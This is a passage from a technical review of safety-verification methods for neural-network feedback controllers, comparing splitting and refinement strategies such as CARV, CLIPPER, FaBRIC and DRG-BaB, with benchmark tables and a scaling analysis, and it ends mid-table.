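Each box still grows by a factor of 16, but it starts smaller, and its centre stays in the right place. With a neural policy, smaller boxes also give tighter bounds on the network. However, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

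### Uniform and contraction-guided partitions

The simplest method divides the start set into equal boxes. It puts as much work into boxes that shrink by themselves as into boxes that grow quickly, and it makes all its cuts at the start, although the error may only become serious later.

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, make the cuts along the way. At each control step, their algorithm

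1. follows each box for a fraction of the step, such as a tenth, and measures how much its width has changed,
2. uses this to estimate the width at the end of the step, so that growth of 2% in the first tenth becomes 1.02¹⁰, or about 22%, and
3. if the estimate is above a limit set by the user, goes back to the start of the step and halves the box along every state variable.

The algorithm repeats this for the pieces until it reaches a maximum depth.

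Bounding the network's output usually takes the most computation, but the algorithm doesn't have to repeat this step after every cut. If two linear functions enclose the output everywhere in a box, they also enclose it in every piece of that box. The algorithm therefore has two depth limits. It bounds the network separately for each piece down to the first limit. Between the first and second limits, it reuses the bounds from the larger box and recomputes only the motion of each piece.

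Harapanahalli and colleagues prove a bound that explains what each kind of cut achieves. Leaving out a similar term for outside disturbances, the distance between the edge of the box and the true trajectory after time t is at most

eᶜᵗ · w + ℓ · ((eᶜᵗ − 1) / c) · e_N.

Here w is the initial distance (at most the width of the starting box), e_N is the largest error in the network bounds, and ℓ measures how strongly the command affects the motion. The rate c describes how quickly boxes grow in that part of the state space. If c is negative, the system contracts and the first term decays. Cutting a box reduces w, and analyzing the network again after the cut also reduces e_N.

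In one experiment, a policy with hidden layers of only 10 and 5 neurons pushed an object along a line, with two state variables. A uniform partition into 16 boxes, each with its own network analysis, gave a final set with an area of 0.15 in 0.26 seconds. Adding four levels of cuts that needed no new network analysis reduced the area to 0.009 and took 1.47 seconds. The adaptive algorithm, with the same depth limits, reached 0.0075 in 0.83 seconds. Most of the improvement in precision therefore came from the added cuts, and choosing where to make them reduced the time by about 40%.

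Errors in the network bounds seem to have mattered more for a vehicle with four state variables, controlled by a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Analysing the network again at the second level of cuts reduced the volume of the final set from 1.99 to 0.80 but increased the time from 1.9 to 4.3 seconds. Making the same kinds of cuts adaptively gave a volume of 0.79 in 3.3 seconds, a fairly modest saving.

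Contraction-guided partitioning has the same weakness as splitting by the probability spread, because it does not account for danger. The algorithm splits a box that grows quickly even if the box is far from any obstacle.

### Refining only the sets that touch the unsafe region

*Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober and How, 2024) introduces CARV, a method based on the observation that a loose reachable set is acceptable as long as it doesn't intersect the unsafe region. CARV reduces the wrapping effect by computing boxes less often instead of splitting them.

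A verifier can compute each reachable set from the previous one, which is fast but adds wrapping error at every step. It can also compute several steps together, with one copy of the policy and the environment for each step, and draw a box only at the end. For the rotating square, two 45-degree turns computed together are a 90-degree turn, which adds no error. Combining more steps takes more time and memory, so CARV limits how many it combines.

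CARV computes one-step sets until one touches the unsafe region. It then searches the earlier sets, up to the limit, for one already computed by the multi-step method, and recomputes the unsafe set directly from it. If there is no such set, or if the result still touches the unsafe region, CARV rebuilds a chain of sets from the start, making each jump as long as the limit allows. If that also fails, it stops without a proof. If either attempt succeeds, it returns to one-step sets. Like CEGAR, CARV refines when it finds a possible safety violation, but it doesn't check whether the violation is real.

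Rober and How tested CARV on a simulated ground robot that steers around two circular obstacles. The state had three variables (two for position and one for heading), the policy had hidden layers of 40, 20 and 10 neurons, and the proof had to cover 52 steps. These were the results in 2024:

| Method | Time (seconds) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform partition, one-step sets | 540 | proved safe |
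| Multi-step sets only, each computed from the start | – | out of memory after 40 sets and 390 seconds |
| One-step sets, with a multi-step set every 10 steps | 9.7 | no proof |
| CARV, at most 10 steps together | 9.3 | proved safe |

The uniform partition needed 6 × 6 × 18 = 648 boxes. Following each for 52 steps took 33,696 set computations and used all 32 GB of the computer's memory. CARV needed only one-step sets until about step 35, when one of them touched the second obstacle. It then rebuilt the chain in jumps of 10 steps.

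The comparison with the fixed schedule is the fairest test of the refinement rule, because both methods use the same two kinds of set. The schedule takes about as long as CARV but places its precise sets without regard to the obstacles. Rober and How tried limits from 6 to 24 on the number of steps computed together. The schedule succeeded only at 8, while CARV succeeded at every limit from 8 up. The comparison with partitioning is less informative, because Rober and How found the 648 boxes by trial and error and did not test an adaptive partition.

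They also enlarged the obstacles, whose original radii were 2.2 and 1.6, to see when each proof would fail. The fixed schedule failed when both radii grew by 0.002. The uniform partition still worked with an increase of 0.11, and CARV with 0.20, or 0.29 if it could take 24 steps together. No method that encloses the reachable states in upright boxes could have proved safety with an increase above 0.33. On this task, using fewer boxes took less computation and was more precise than using smaller ones.

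### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

Verifiers of single networks often split the problem by hidden neuron instead. A hidden neuron typically outputs max(z, 0) for an input z. If z has the same sign everywhere in a box, the linear bounds on the neuron are exact. They are inexact for unstable neurons, for which z can have either sign. If z lies between −1 and 3, for example, the tightest linear upper bound is 0.75(z + 1), which equals 0.75 at z = 0, where the neuron outputs 0.

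The verifier can halve the box, which may make the neuron stable in each half. It can also consider the cases z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 separately, which makes the neuron exactly linear in each. The second method removes that neuron's error without cutting the inputs. However, bounds computed neuron by neuron don't automatically use the condition on z to tighten the rest of the calculation. β-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, adds a penalty for breaking the condition and adjusts the penalty's weight to get the best bound.

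In a closed loop, the environment is another source of error, because its equations are usually not linear. A verifier can bound such an equation between two linear functions, and splitting the range of states brings the bounds closer together. For example, x² lies between 2x − 1 and 2x when x is between 0 and 2, so the gap is 1. If the verifier splits the range at 1, the best linear bounds in each half are 0.25 apart.

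### CLIPPER

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, combine these kinds of cut in a branch-and-bound algorithm called CLIPPER. The algorithm represents the whole run as one large calculation, with a copy of the policy and the environment for every time step. It bounds the result and checks the property. If the bounds are too loose and it finds no real counterexample, it makes one of these cuts and treats each part as a new problem:

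- It can cut the range of a state variable at the start or at any later step. This tightens the enclosure of every equation that uses the variable at that step.
- It can split a neuron in any copy of the policy.

CLIPPER chooses each cut by computing how sensitive the final bound is to each variable and neuron. It makes the cut with the largest estimated effect, usually at the middle of the range. It drops each part as soon as it has proved that part safe, and the proof is complete when no parts are left.

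Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for tools that verify neural controllers. They converted the continuous-time problems to discrete time steps and ran all the tools on the same versions. In four of the problems the property was false, so the tools could only compute reachable sets. These are the results for the eight problems in which there was something to prove, with times in seconds:

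| Task | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Steps | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | CORA | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 12 | 60 | 10 |
| Cart with a rotating actuator | 4 | 3 × 100 | 20 | 0.7 | 562 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | 79 | 3,941 | 13 | no proof |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | 3.5 | unsupported | no proof | 20 |
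| Navigation, standard policy | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 865 | unsupported | 265 | no proof |
| Navigation, robust policy | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 106 | unsupported | 7.4 | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | no proof | unsupported | no proof | no proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | no proof | unsupported | no proof | no proof |

OvertPoly, CLIPPER's closest predecessor, encloses the equations of motion in a similar way but encodes the whole problem as a mixed-integer program. CLIPPER was between 24 and about 800 times faster on the three tasks in the table that OvertPoly supports. CLIPPER also accepts kinds of neuron that OvertPoly can't encode, such as those with smooth, S-shaped outputs. Another tool, CROWN-Reach, proved only the attitude-control property, in 2.4 seconds.

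CLIPPER's lead over CORA is smaller. Akinwande and colleagues count ten solved problems for CLIPPER and eight for CORA, but this includes the four with false properties. CLIPPER proved six properties and CORA proved five. CORA was 3 to 14 times faster on the unicycle and navigation tasks. It uses zonotopes, which can turn with the set they enclose, while CLIPPER outputs upright boxes. The vehicles in these tasks change heading, which rotates the set, as in the example of the square, so CLIPPER has to make more cuts.

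The largest systems with a completed proof had six state variables. The quadrotor has 12, and no tool could prove its property, although the property is true. CLIPPER computed reachable sets for an aeroplane with 12 variables in 15 seconds, compared with 61 seconds for immrax, but the aeroplane's property was false, so it could not be proved.

CLIPPER did not split any neurons in these problems. The networks were small, and most of the error came from the equations of motion. In the unicycle task, only 7 of the 500 neurons were unstable during the first pass. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether combining neuron splits with the other cuts helps. Akinwande and colleagues expect neuron splits to be necessary for some problems with larger, image-based controllers.

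Cutting sets at later steps had a clearer effect. On two tasks, Akinwande and colleagues compared it with cutting only the start set, allowing 96 pieces in both cases. Cutting at later steps reduced the final set's volume by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7, but took 15% to 25% longer.

### Working backwards from the unsafe states

A verifier can also start from the unsafe region and look for every state that could lead there. If none of them is a start state, the policy is safe. Bak and Tran searched backward in this way from all possible collisions in ACAS Xu.

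Going backwards through a neural network is difficult because bounding the network requires a region of states, and that region is what the verifier is trying to find. *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and colleagues, 2022) first ignores the network and finds all states from which at least one possible command could reach the target. It then bounds the network's output over this region and keeps only the states from which a command within the bounds could reach the target.

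For example, if an obstacle covers positions 0 to 1 on a line and a robot can move up to 1 m in either direction, a robot that hits the obstacle could have come from anywhere between −1 and 2. If the policy always moves the robot between 0.5 and 1 m to the right in this region, it must have come from between −1 and 0.5.

The verifier can tighten the result by splitting the region of possible previous states and bounding the network separately on each piece. Rober and colleagues show that this eventually stops helping. To go back a second step, the verifier again needs bounds on the policy's last move before the obstacle. These must hold for the whole box from the first step, so they are looser than the bounds for the individual pieces, and splitting at the second step doesn't change them. Splitting the target avoids this because each piece of the target has its own, smaller sets at every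 step back. Using both kinds of split reduced the error to nearly a tenth of what either achieved alone in the same computation time. Their method is for environments with linear equations of motion.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) extends backward analysis to nonlinear equations and combines it with forward analysis. Its algorithm, FaBRIC, divides the horizon into F forward steps and B backward steps. It proves a policy safe if none of the forward sets touches the unsafe region and the last forward set doesn't overlap any of the backward sets. Each analysis covers only part of the horizon, so it accumulates error over fewer steps.

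For the backward part, FaBRIC first assumes the previous state could be anywhere in the system's operating range. It computes a box of possible previous states, uses it as the new range, and repeats the calculation with the tighter bounds that result. It stops when the improvement falls below 1% or after ten rounds. With six state variables, this made the backward set about 200 times smaller in volume than a single round did. For the medium-sized network, it also increased the running time from 91 seconds to 1,060.

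Akinwande and colleagues compared FaBRIC with forward analysis alone, using the method behind OvertPoly. They tried three network sizes for each task. These are the times in seconds for the largest networks:

| Task | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Steps | Forward only | FaBRIC, avoiding unsafe states | FaBRIC, reaching a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 4 | 3 × 200 | 20 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 17 |
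| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 1,000 | 50 | 2,928 | 409 | 385 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 128 | 10 | 7,223 | 4,182 | 10,659 |

Backward analysis wasted time on the easy cart task. On the unicycle task, it sped up the safety proof by a factor of seven with the largest network and more than four with the smaller ones. The speedup for attitude control was about 1.7. Proving that the system reaches a goal is harder because the verifier needs a set of states that are certain to reach it, not just a set containing every state that might. Forward analysis can check both safety and reaching the goal in one run, while FaBRIC needs two, so FaBRIC took twice as long overall for attitude control.

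The times for CLIPPER and FaBRIC are not directly comparable, even on tasks with the same name. The attitude-control problem, for instance, has 30 steps in one evaluation and 10 in the other, and the networks differ. FaBRIC's advantage was also measured against the older forward method, which CLIPPER has since outperformed by a wide margin. Replacing that method with CLIPPER might speed up FaBRIC's forward part, but it would also make forward analysis alone a stronger baseline.

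## Which rule for choosing splits works best?

No published study seems to have run all these rules on the same policies, so nobody has measured which works best for closed-loop safety. Researchers have compared guided with unguided splitting, and have run one fairly direct test inside a verifier for single decisions. The arguments for particular rules are mostly based on what each rule measures. By that reasoning, the better rules account for both how dangerous a cell might be and how likely the closed loop is to reach it.

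### An invented example with three cells

Suppose a policy may fail with probability at most 0.05. The closed loop reaches one of the three cells below or ends up somewhere safe. The numbers are invented.

| Cell | Probability of reaching it | Probability spread | Failure bounds | Contribution to the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 to 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.20 |
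| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0 to 1 | 0.01 |

The total upper bound is 0.21, so the verifier has to refine. If it chooses splits by probability spread, it splits C first and then A. Even if C is perfectly safe, the bound only falls to 0.20, and splitting A achieves nothing because A was already safe. The verifier may never split B, because B's spread is only 0.1.

Splitting by the outcome gap alone also starts with C, which has the widest bounds, but takes B next. If the verifier multiplies each gap by the chance of reaching the cell, it gets 0.20 for B and 0.01 for C, so it starts with B. Following the counterexample also leads to B, because the path through B is the most probable way to fail and exceeds the threshold by itself. If B is safe, the total failure probability is at most 0.01 and the verifier is finished. Constraint-aware refinement of reachable sets would also ignore A, but it has no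 probabilities for choosing between B and C.

The example leaves out some difficulties. If only half of B is dangerous, the model may still allow the full 0.4 to go to that half, in which case splitting B doesn't lower the bound. The 0.4 may also be too high, for example, if the policy's action probabilities vary widely across the start cell and the true chance of entering B is at most 0.05. Splitting the start cell by its spread could then reduce B's contribution to 0.025 and the total to 0.035, which would prove the policy safe without splitting B.

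Junges and Spaan have already weighted the gap in a method for analysing programs that repeatedly call similar subroutines. They first treated all subroutines as equally important. After some experiments, they multiplied the width of each subroutine's bounds by the expected number of visits to it, which they call a crucial improvement. Their published timings compare the whole method with analysing every subroutine separately, so they don't isolate the effect of the weights. On a model with 173,857 subroutines, the method took 48 seconds to bring the lower bound to within 5% of the upper one, compared with 552 seconds for separate analysis. On a model with 9,801 subroutines, it took 46 seconds, compared with 23 for separate analysis.

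### Guided and unguided splitting

There is stronger evidence that guided splitting works better than uniform splitting. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) compares guided partitioning with a uniform grid for the same policy, which controls an object moving along a line. Guided partitioning split the regions that contributed most to the error, and it reduced the error faster. It stopped when it matched the result of a uniform partition into 100 × 100 pieces.

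*CTMCs with Imprecisely Timed Observations* (2024) reports a similar advantage for guided splitting in systems that change at random moments and are observed at uncertain times. The verifier groups the possible observation times into intervals. Splitting every interval doubles the number of states and actions in each round, and the number of transitions grows exponentially. A guided strategy that narrowed only the relevant probability ranges converged in the same way without the severe growth.

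Both comparisons use a weak baseline, since a uniform grid doesn't take the problem into account. *Specification-Guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (2019) compares a newer method with a stronger baseline, which splits every undecided cell. The newer method scores cells by the paths that run through them and splits those most likely to reduce the undecided volume. It left less of the state space undecided before the model became too large. In the worst case, though, it still splits every cell, and the model doubles in size each round.

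### A direct test inside a neural network verifier

The closest direct test is in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, which presents DRG-BaB. The task is to check whether small changes to an image can change a classifier's answer. The verifier, α-β-CROWN, splits hidden neurons into the cases z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0, and the rule determines which neuron to split next.

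When the proof fails, the verifier already has a linear lower bound on the safety margin, w·x + b, where x is the list of pixel values. Finding the image with the lowest bound is easy. Each pixel takes its lowest permitted value if its weight in w is positive, and its highest if the weight is negative. DRG-BaB runs the real network on this image. If the network gets it wrong, the property is false. Otherwise the image is a false counterexample, and DRG-BaB gives each unstable neuron the score

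score = (neuron's influence on the bound) × (relaxation gap at the counterexample).

The relaxation gap is the distance between the neuron's output and its linear upper bound. DRG-BaB ignores errors in the linear lower bound because the verifier can reduce them without splitting, by changing the bound's slope.

The paper uses two neurons with equal influence to explain why width is a poor guide:

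| Neuron | Range of z | Width | Linear upper bound | z at the counterexample | Bound there | Output | Relaxation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | −2 to 18 | 20 | 0.9z + 1.8 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Narrow | −4 to 4 | 8 | 0.5z + 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |

A rule based on width would split the wide neuron, even though its bound is fairly tight at the point that blocks the proof, a case the paper calls "wide but tight". Splitting the narrow neuron removes an error twice as large.

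This is a good argument against using width but a weaker one for following counterexamples. The wide neuron's largest gap is 1.8, at z = 0, and the narrow neuron's is 2.0, so a rule that compared the largest gaps would also choose the narrow neuron, without needing a counterexample.

The experiments don't include a rule based on width alone. They compare DRG-BaB with BaBSR, which estimates how sensitive the bound is to each neuron over the whole region, and with FSB, which tries out possible splits before choosing one. These are the averages for three networks that classify small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and one that reads handwritten digits (MNIST):

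| Network | Branches, BaBSR | Branches, DRG-BaB | Branches, FSB | Seconds, BaBSR | Seconds, DRG-BaB | Seconds, FSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 | 9.8 | 7.1 | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 | 25.2 | 30.9 | 19.6 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 | 40.7 | 29.4 | 26.1 |
| MNIST | 911 | 996 | 651 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 8.4 |

DRG-BaB had better averages than BaBSR on two networks and worse ones on the other two. On the Wide network, it was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of the problems, but a few hard ones produced very large search trees. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks and had the lowest average time on three.

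Further tests varied the parts of the score. When DRG-BaB measured the gaps at the centre of the region instead of at the counterexample, the average number of branches rose from 8 to 11 on the Deep network and from 52,884 to 79,847 on the Wide one. Counting the lower-bound errors as well had a much larger effect. On problems that both versions solved, it raised the average from 9 branches to 976 on the Deep network and from 227 to 1,334 on the Wide one. Measuring at the counterexample therefore helped, but most of the improvement came from not splitting neurons whose errors the verifier could reduce in other ways.

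It is hard to tell how much of this applies to closed-loop policies. The tests cover single decisions by image classifiers, with no environment and no sequence of steps. The researchers avoided control problems such as ACAS Xu because splitting the inputs works well when there are only a few of them. Most of the policies in the previous sections also have only a few inputs.

### The cost of choosing a split

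A rule that chooses better splits can still be slower. On the Deep network, FSB needed fewer branches than DRG-BaB but took 45% longer, because it tests several splits before choosing one. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the same trade-off for abstraction in general, where algorithms that build smaller models take longer to build them.

In the closed loop, splitting by the spread requires Bacci and Parker's sampling and slow optimiser, while splitting by the outcome gap requires solving the whole model. Junges and Spaan reduce the solving time by solving their top-level model only once every eight rounds, so the priorities are slightly out of date between solves.

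How much computation CEGAR needs depends heavily on the form of the counterexample. *Making Abstraction Refinement Efficient in Model Checking* (2010) points out that even the standard step of separating the states in a cell is NP-hard, so verifiers use shortcuts. Probabilities make refinement harder. If the counterexample is a single path, the verifier checks each of its cells once and usually splits one. Chadha and Viswanathan show that when the counterexample is a small Markov decision process with loops, the verifier may have to check the same cell several times and split several cells in one refinement. DRG-BaB avoids most of this computation because it gets its counterexample from a bound the verifier has already computed.

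### Chasing one counterexample at a time

CEGAR can take many rounds to remove counterexamples that are nearly the same. In the three-cell example, suppose B's contribution of 0.20 comes from 200 separate paths, each with probability 0.001. If every refinement removed only one path, the verifier would need 160 rounds to bring the total down from 0.21 to 0.05. Real refinements often remove many paths at once, but this isn't guaranteed. The outcome gap adds up all the paths through a cell, so it ranks B above C from the start.

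One possible remedy is to refine from several counterexamples at once, which researchers have tried in conventional model checking. Another is to change the order of the search. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a verifier that keeps the same splitting rule but first explores the parts that seem most likely to contain a real counterexample. This can save a lot of time if the network is unsafe, since one real counterexample ends the search, but the order matters much less if the network is safe, because the verifier then has to check every part.

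Following counterexamples one at a time also makes it hard to use many processors, because each round of ordinary CEGAR depends on the model from the previous round. Splitting by the spread is easier to divide among processors, since the verifier can examine each cell separately. Splitting by the outcome gap falls in between. The verifier can split many cells at once, but the processors then have to wait while it solves the model again.

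Counterexample guidance can run in parallel, however. DRG-BaB finds a separate counterexample for each part of the problem and handles thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. It avoids exact linear programming, which would give more precise counterexamples, partly because those solvers usually run on ordinary processors and would delay the rest of the computation.

### Why refinement may never finish

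Refinement always ends if there are finitely many states, but with continuous states it can go on forever, even if the policy is safe.

For example, the braking car needs exactly 19.6 m to stop from 14 m/s, so it is only just safe starting that far from the obstacle. Any cell that extends beyond this state in every direction also contains states in which the car is slightly faster and crashes. Halving the cell leaves a smaller cell with the same problem, unless the cuts fall exactly on 19.6 m and 14 m/s.

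The same can happen with a probability threshold. Suppose the verifier's upper bound exceeds the true failure probability by the width of the cells. With a threshold of 0.05 and a true probability of 0.04, cells of width 0.01 are small enough. With a true probability of 0.049, the width can be at most 0.001. If the true probability is exactly 0.05, the policy meets the requirement, but no positive width is small enough to prove it.

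These proofs therefore need a safety margin, but a margin isn't always enough. The bounds must also approach the true value as the cells shrink, and the usual way of building IMDPs doesn't guarantee this. In the 2019 method that scores cells by their paths, the undecided volume approaches zero in the long run but doesn't have to fall in every round, so one round without progress is not a reason to stop refining.

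By contrast, splitting by the spread always ends for a softmax policy over a bounded region and a fixed number of steps, whether or not there is a safety margin. The policy's action probabilities change continuously, so sufficiently small cells always bring the spread below φ. But the resulting bound may still be above the threshold, and then the verifier finishes without an answer.

In practice, verifiers limit the number of refinements. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) recommends stopping CEGAR when it rules out the counterexample or reaches a set number of refinements. Stopping early is sound as long as the verifier reports the remaining cells as undecided.

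### What the VeRAPAk proof guarantees

*Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for VeRAPAk, a verifier for single neural networks. VeRAPAk keeps a queue of undecided regions. It passes each one to an outside verifier, splits it if the verifier returns "unknown", and puts the pieces back in the queue. A region on the border between safe and unsafe inputs could keep this loop running forever.

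Davis and colleagues modelled the partitioning engine in Dafny, a programming language in which a computer checks proofs about the code. They proved that

- the pieces of a region together cover all of it,
- no two pieces overlap, except at their edges, and
- the splitting ends after a finite number of steps.

A safety proof requires full coverage. If the program lost a piece that contained a dangerous input, the verifier could prove all the other pieces safe and wrongly report that the network was safe.

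The proof that splitting ends relies on the limited precision of computer numbers. If a region starts with width W and each split divides it by d, its width after K splits is W/dᴷ. The smallest distance that the proof allows for is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, so the number of splits along one variable is at most

K = log_d(W / 2⁻¹⁴⁹), rounded up.

With N variables, the limit is N × K. The Dafny model gives each region a budget of this size and reduces it with every split.

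This limit is far too large to be a useful estimate of the running time. For a region of width 1 that the program halves along one of four variables at a time, K is 149 and the limit is 596 successive splits. In the worst case, that produces 2⁵⁹⁶ pieces, or more than 10¹⁷⁹. The proof also doesn't guarantee a verdict, since it covers the case where the outside verifier returns "unknown" every time and the program stops because its budget has run out.

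The guarantee also depends on the other parts of VeRAPAk. The outside verifier must call a region safe only if every input in it is safe, and any counterexample it returns must be real. The Dafny model uses exact real numbers, while the Python program rounds its results. Davis and colleagues tested the Python functions on 100,000 generated regions and found no violations, allowing for small rounding errors. This is good evidence that the program matches the model, but it isn't part of the proof.

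### Why published results can't be ranked

Researchers have mostly compared each splitting rule with other kinds of method or with variants of itself. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), the first tests of policy predicate abstraction compared it with ordinary predicate abstraction, full enumeration of the states and bounded model checking. Bacci and Parker varied the cell shape and the threshold φ. Harapanahalli and colleagues compared their partitioning algorithm with other ways of computing reachable sets.

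The test problems also have little in common:

| Approach | States | Policy's output | Steps covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEGAR with predicates (2026) | Bounded integers | One action | Unlimited | Bounds on the failure probability |
| Probability spread (2022) | Continuous | Action probabilities | Mostly 6 to 20 | Upper bound on the failure probability |
| Constraint-aware refinement (2024) | Continuous | A continuous command | 52 | Whether failure is possible |

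Times can't be compared across rows. A proof for unlimited steps is stronger than one for seven steps, but integer states make some parts of the problem easier. Splitting by the outcome gap has no comparable row because researchers have mostly tested it on models without a neural policy.

Even results for the same task can be misleading. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four tools ran on the same hardware and the same 12 closed-loop problems. CORA proved the attitude-control and quadrotor properties in 5 and 33 seconds, although it failed to prove either in the CLIPPER experiments. This could be because the competition used continuous time rather than discrete steps, or because CORA's developers had tuned its settings for each competition problem.

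The organisers say that the competition isn't meant to rank the tools. It is even less suited to ranking splitting rules, because the tools also use different shapes for their sets and different methods for the equations of motion. For example, immrax assumes that the policy updates its command continuously, while the original problems update it at fixed intervals. Assumptions about the environment can also reverse the result. In an aircraft problem with a given initial climb rate, CORA proved that there would be no near-collision if the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, but found a near-collision if the pilot chose the worst one.

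Verification time can depend as much on the policy as on the verifier. On the competition's navigation task, CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify a policy from standard training. It verified a network of the same size, trained to tolerate uncertainty about the state, in 2.3 seconds. This roughly 180-fold difference is larger than most of the differences between splitting rules in the tests above, so a fair comparison of the rules has to use exactly the same networks.

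Marzari and colleagues say that closed-loop verification still has no standard benchmarks because dynamics, uncertainty and requirements over time are hard to model. Their comparison of tools covers only single decisions under sensor noise. Many of the tools performed similarly on ACAS Xu but differed widely on policies trained for tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, so the choice of test problems can also affect which method appears best.

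*Learning to Split* (2025) runs a more controlled test. It compares a learned splitting rule with three fixed ones in the same verifier, Marabou, on the same questions about one ACAS Xu network. All four rules make the same choices for the first three levels of splits, so any later differences come from the rules. These questions also concern single decisions, but the same design would work for closed-loop policies if one verifier supported all the rules.

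## How does the cost grow with the number of state variables?

Suppose a verifier scales each of n state variables to lie between 0 and 1 and cuts the resulting n-dimensional box into cells of side ε. Each variable then has 1/ε intervals, so the number of cells is

(1/ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.1, this gives 100 cells for two variables, a million for six and 10¹² for twelve. Halving ε multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ, or 4 for two variables and 4,096 for twelve. The mathematician Richard Bellman named this growth the "curse of dimensionality" in 1957, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

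On the cruise-control task, Bacci and Parker's verifier took about a second per cell. If each variable is divided into ten intervals, six variables give a million cells, which would take 12 days at that speed. Twelve variables give 10¹² cells, which would take about 32,000 years. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only three more variables in the same time.

### How much adaptive splitting saves

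A verifier can use small cells only where it needs them. It can start with one large cell, halve it along every variable, drop the pieces it can decide, and repeat with the rest. Suppose it can decide every piece except those that the border between safe and unsafe states passes through. The border is a curve with two variables and a surface with three. In general it has n − 1 dimensions, so the number of cells that cover it grows like (1/ε)ⁿ⁻¹.

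In the braking-car example, the border is the curve where the distance equals v²/10. If the verifier cuts the region from 10 to 20 m and from 5 to 15 m/s into 10 × 10 cells, the curve passes through 14 of them. With 100 × 100 cells, it passes through about 140 of the 10,000, and with 1,000 × 1,000 cells, through about 1,400 of the million. The cells from earlier rounds add little to the total. With two variables, the verifier checks at most about four times as many cells as remain undecided at the end, and this factor is smaller with more variables.

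If the undecided set has some other dimension k, the number of cells grows like (1/ε)ᵏ. These are the numbers for ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors:

| State variables | Whole grid | Undecided set of dimension n − 1 | Undecided set of dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 12 | 10¹² | 10¹¹ | 100 |

Removing one dimension from the exponent divides the number of cells by 1/ε, however many variables there are. This is a large reduction for two variables and fine cells, but it still leaves 10¹¹ cells for twelve variables. For large systems, k must be far below n − 1.

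This can happen if the start states differ in only a few variables. Suppose a drone with 12 state variables always starts level and at rest, but can start anywhere in a square area, so only two variables differ between start states. If the environment and policy are deterministic and change smoothly, the states reachable after any number of steps form a two-dimensional surface within the 12-dimensional space. The verifier can then cut the start square into 100 pieces and follow each. If gusts of wind affect all 12 variables independently, the reachable set has 12 dimensions.

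The number of cells can also be small if large regions share the same answer. Feng (2012), in *Dynamic Programming for Structured Continuous Markov Decision Problems*, used this to choose actions in continuous state spaces by dividing the space into regions where the best achievable value is constant.

### When the saving disappears

The (1/ε)ⁿ⁻¹ estimate assumes that the verifier can decide every cell that doesn't touch the border. In practice, its bounds are too loose for this. If the error in the bounds is proportional to ε, a band a few cells thick stays undecided on each side of the border. This multiplies the number of cells by a constant but leaves the exponent at n − 1. If the error doesn't shrink with the cells, as can happen with IMDPs, the band keeps its width and the number of undecided cells grows like (1/ε)ⁿ again.

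The border may also have many folds. If it consists of 100 parallel sheets spaced 0.01 apart, every cell of side 0.1 contains a piece of border, and adaptive splitting saves nothing until the cells are narrower than 0.01. Sharp corners, which are common with neural policies, don't cause this problem as long as the total area of the border stays moderate.

With a probability threshold, the border consists of the states whose failure probability is exactly p_safe. It normally has n − 1 dimensions, but if the failure probability equals p_safe throughout some region, that whole region stays undecided. If a user wants an accurate failure probability for every state, and not just a verdict, the verifier has to refine not only near a border but wherever the probability varies, which may be everywhere.

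The number of pieces also depends on how the verifier cuts the cells. With 12 variables, halving a cell along all of them produces 4,096 pieces, even if k is only 2. The verifier can instead halve the cell along one variable at a time and drop the decided pieces after each cut. It then creates at most 24 pieces for each piece that is still undecided after all 12 cuts.

### The effect of the horizon

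Small errors can grow over time. Suppose two runs of the closed loop that start close together move apart by a factor of at most L per step. After T steps, an initial error of ε can reach Lᵀε. To keep the final error at ε, the verifier has to make the cells Lᵀ times narrower along each variable, which multiplies the number of cells by Lⁿᵀ. For 50 steps, this gives:

| Growth per step, L | Narrower by a factor of | More cells, 2 variables | More cells, 4 variables |
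|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.6 | 2.7 times | 7.3 times |
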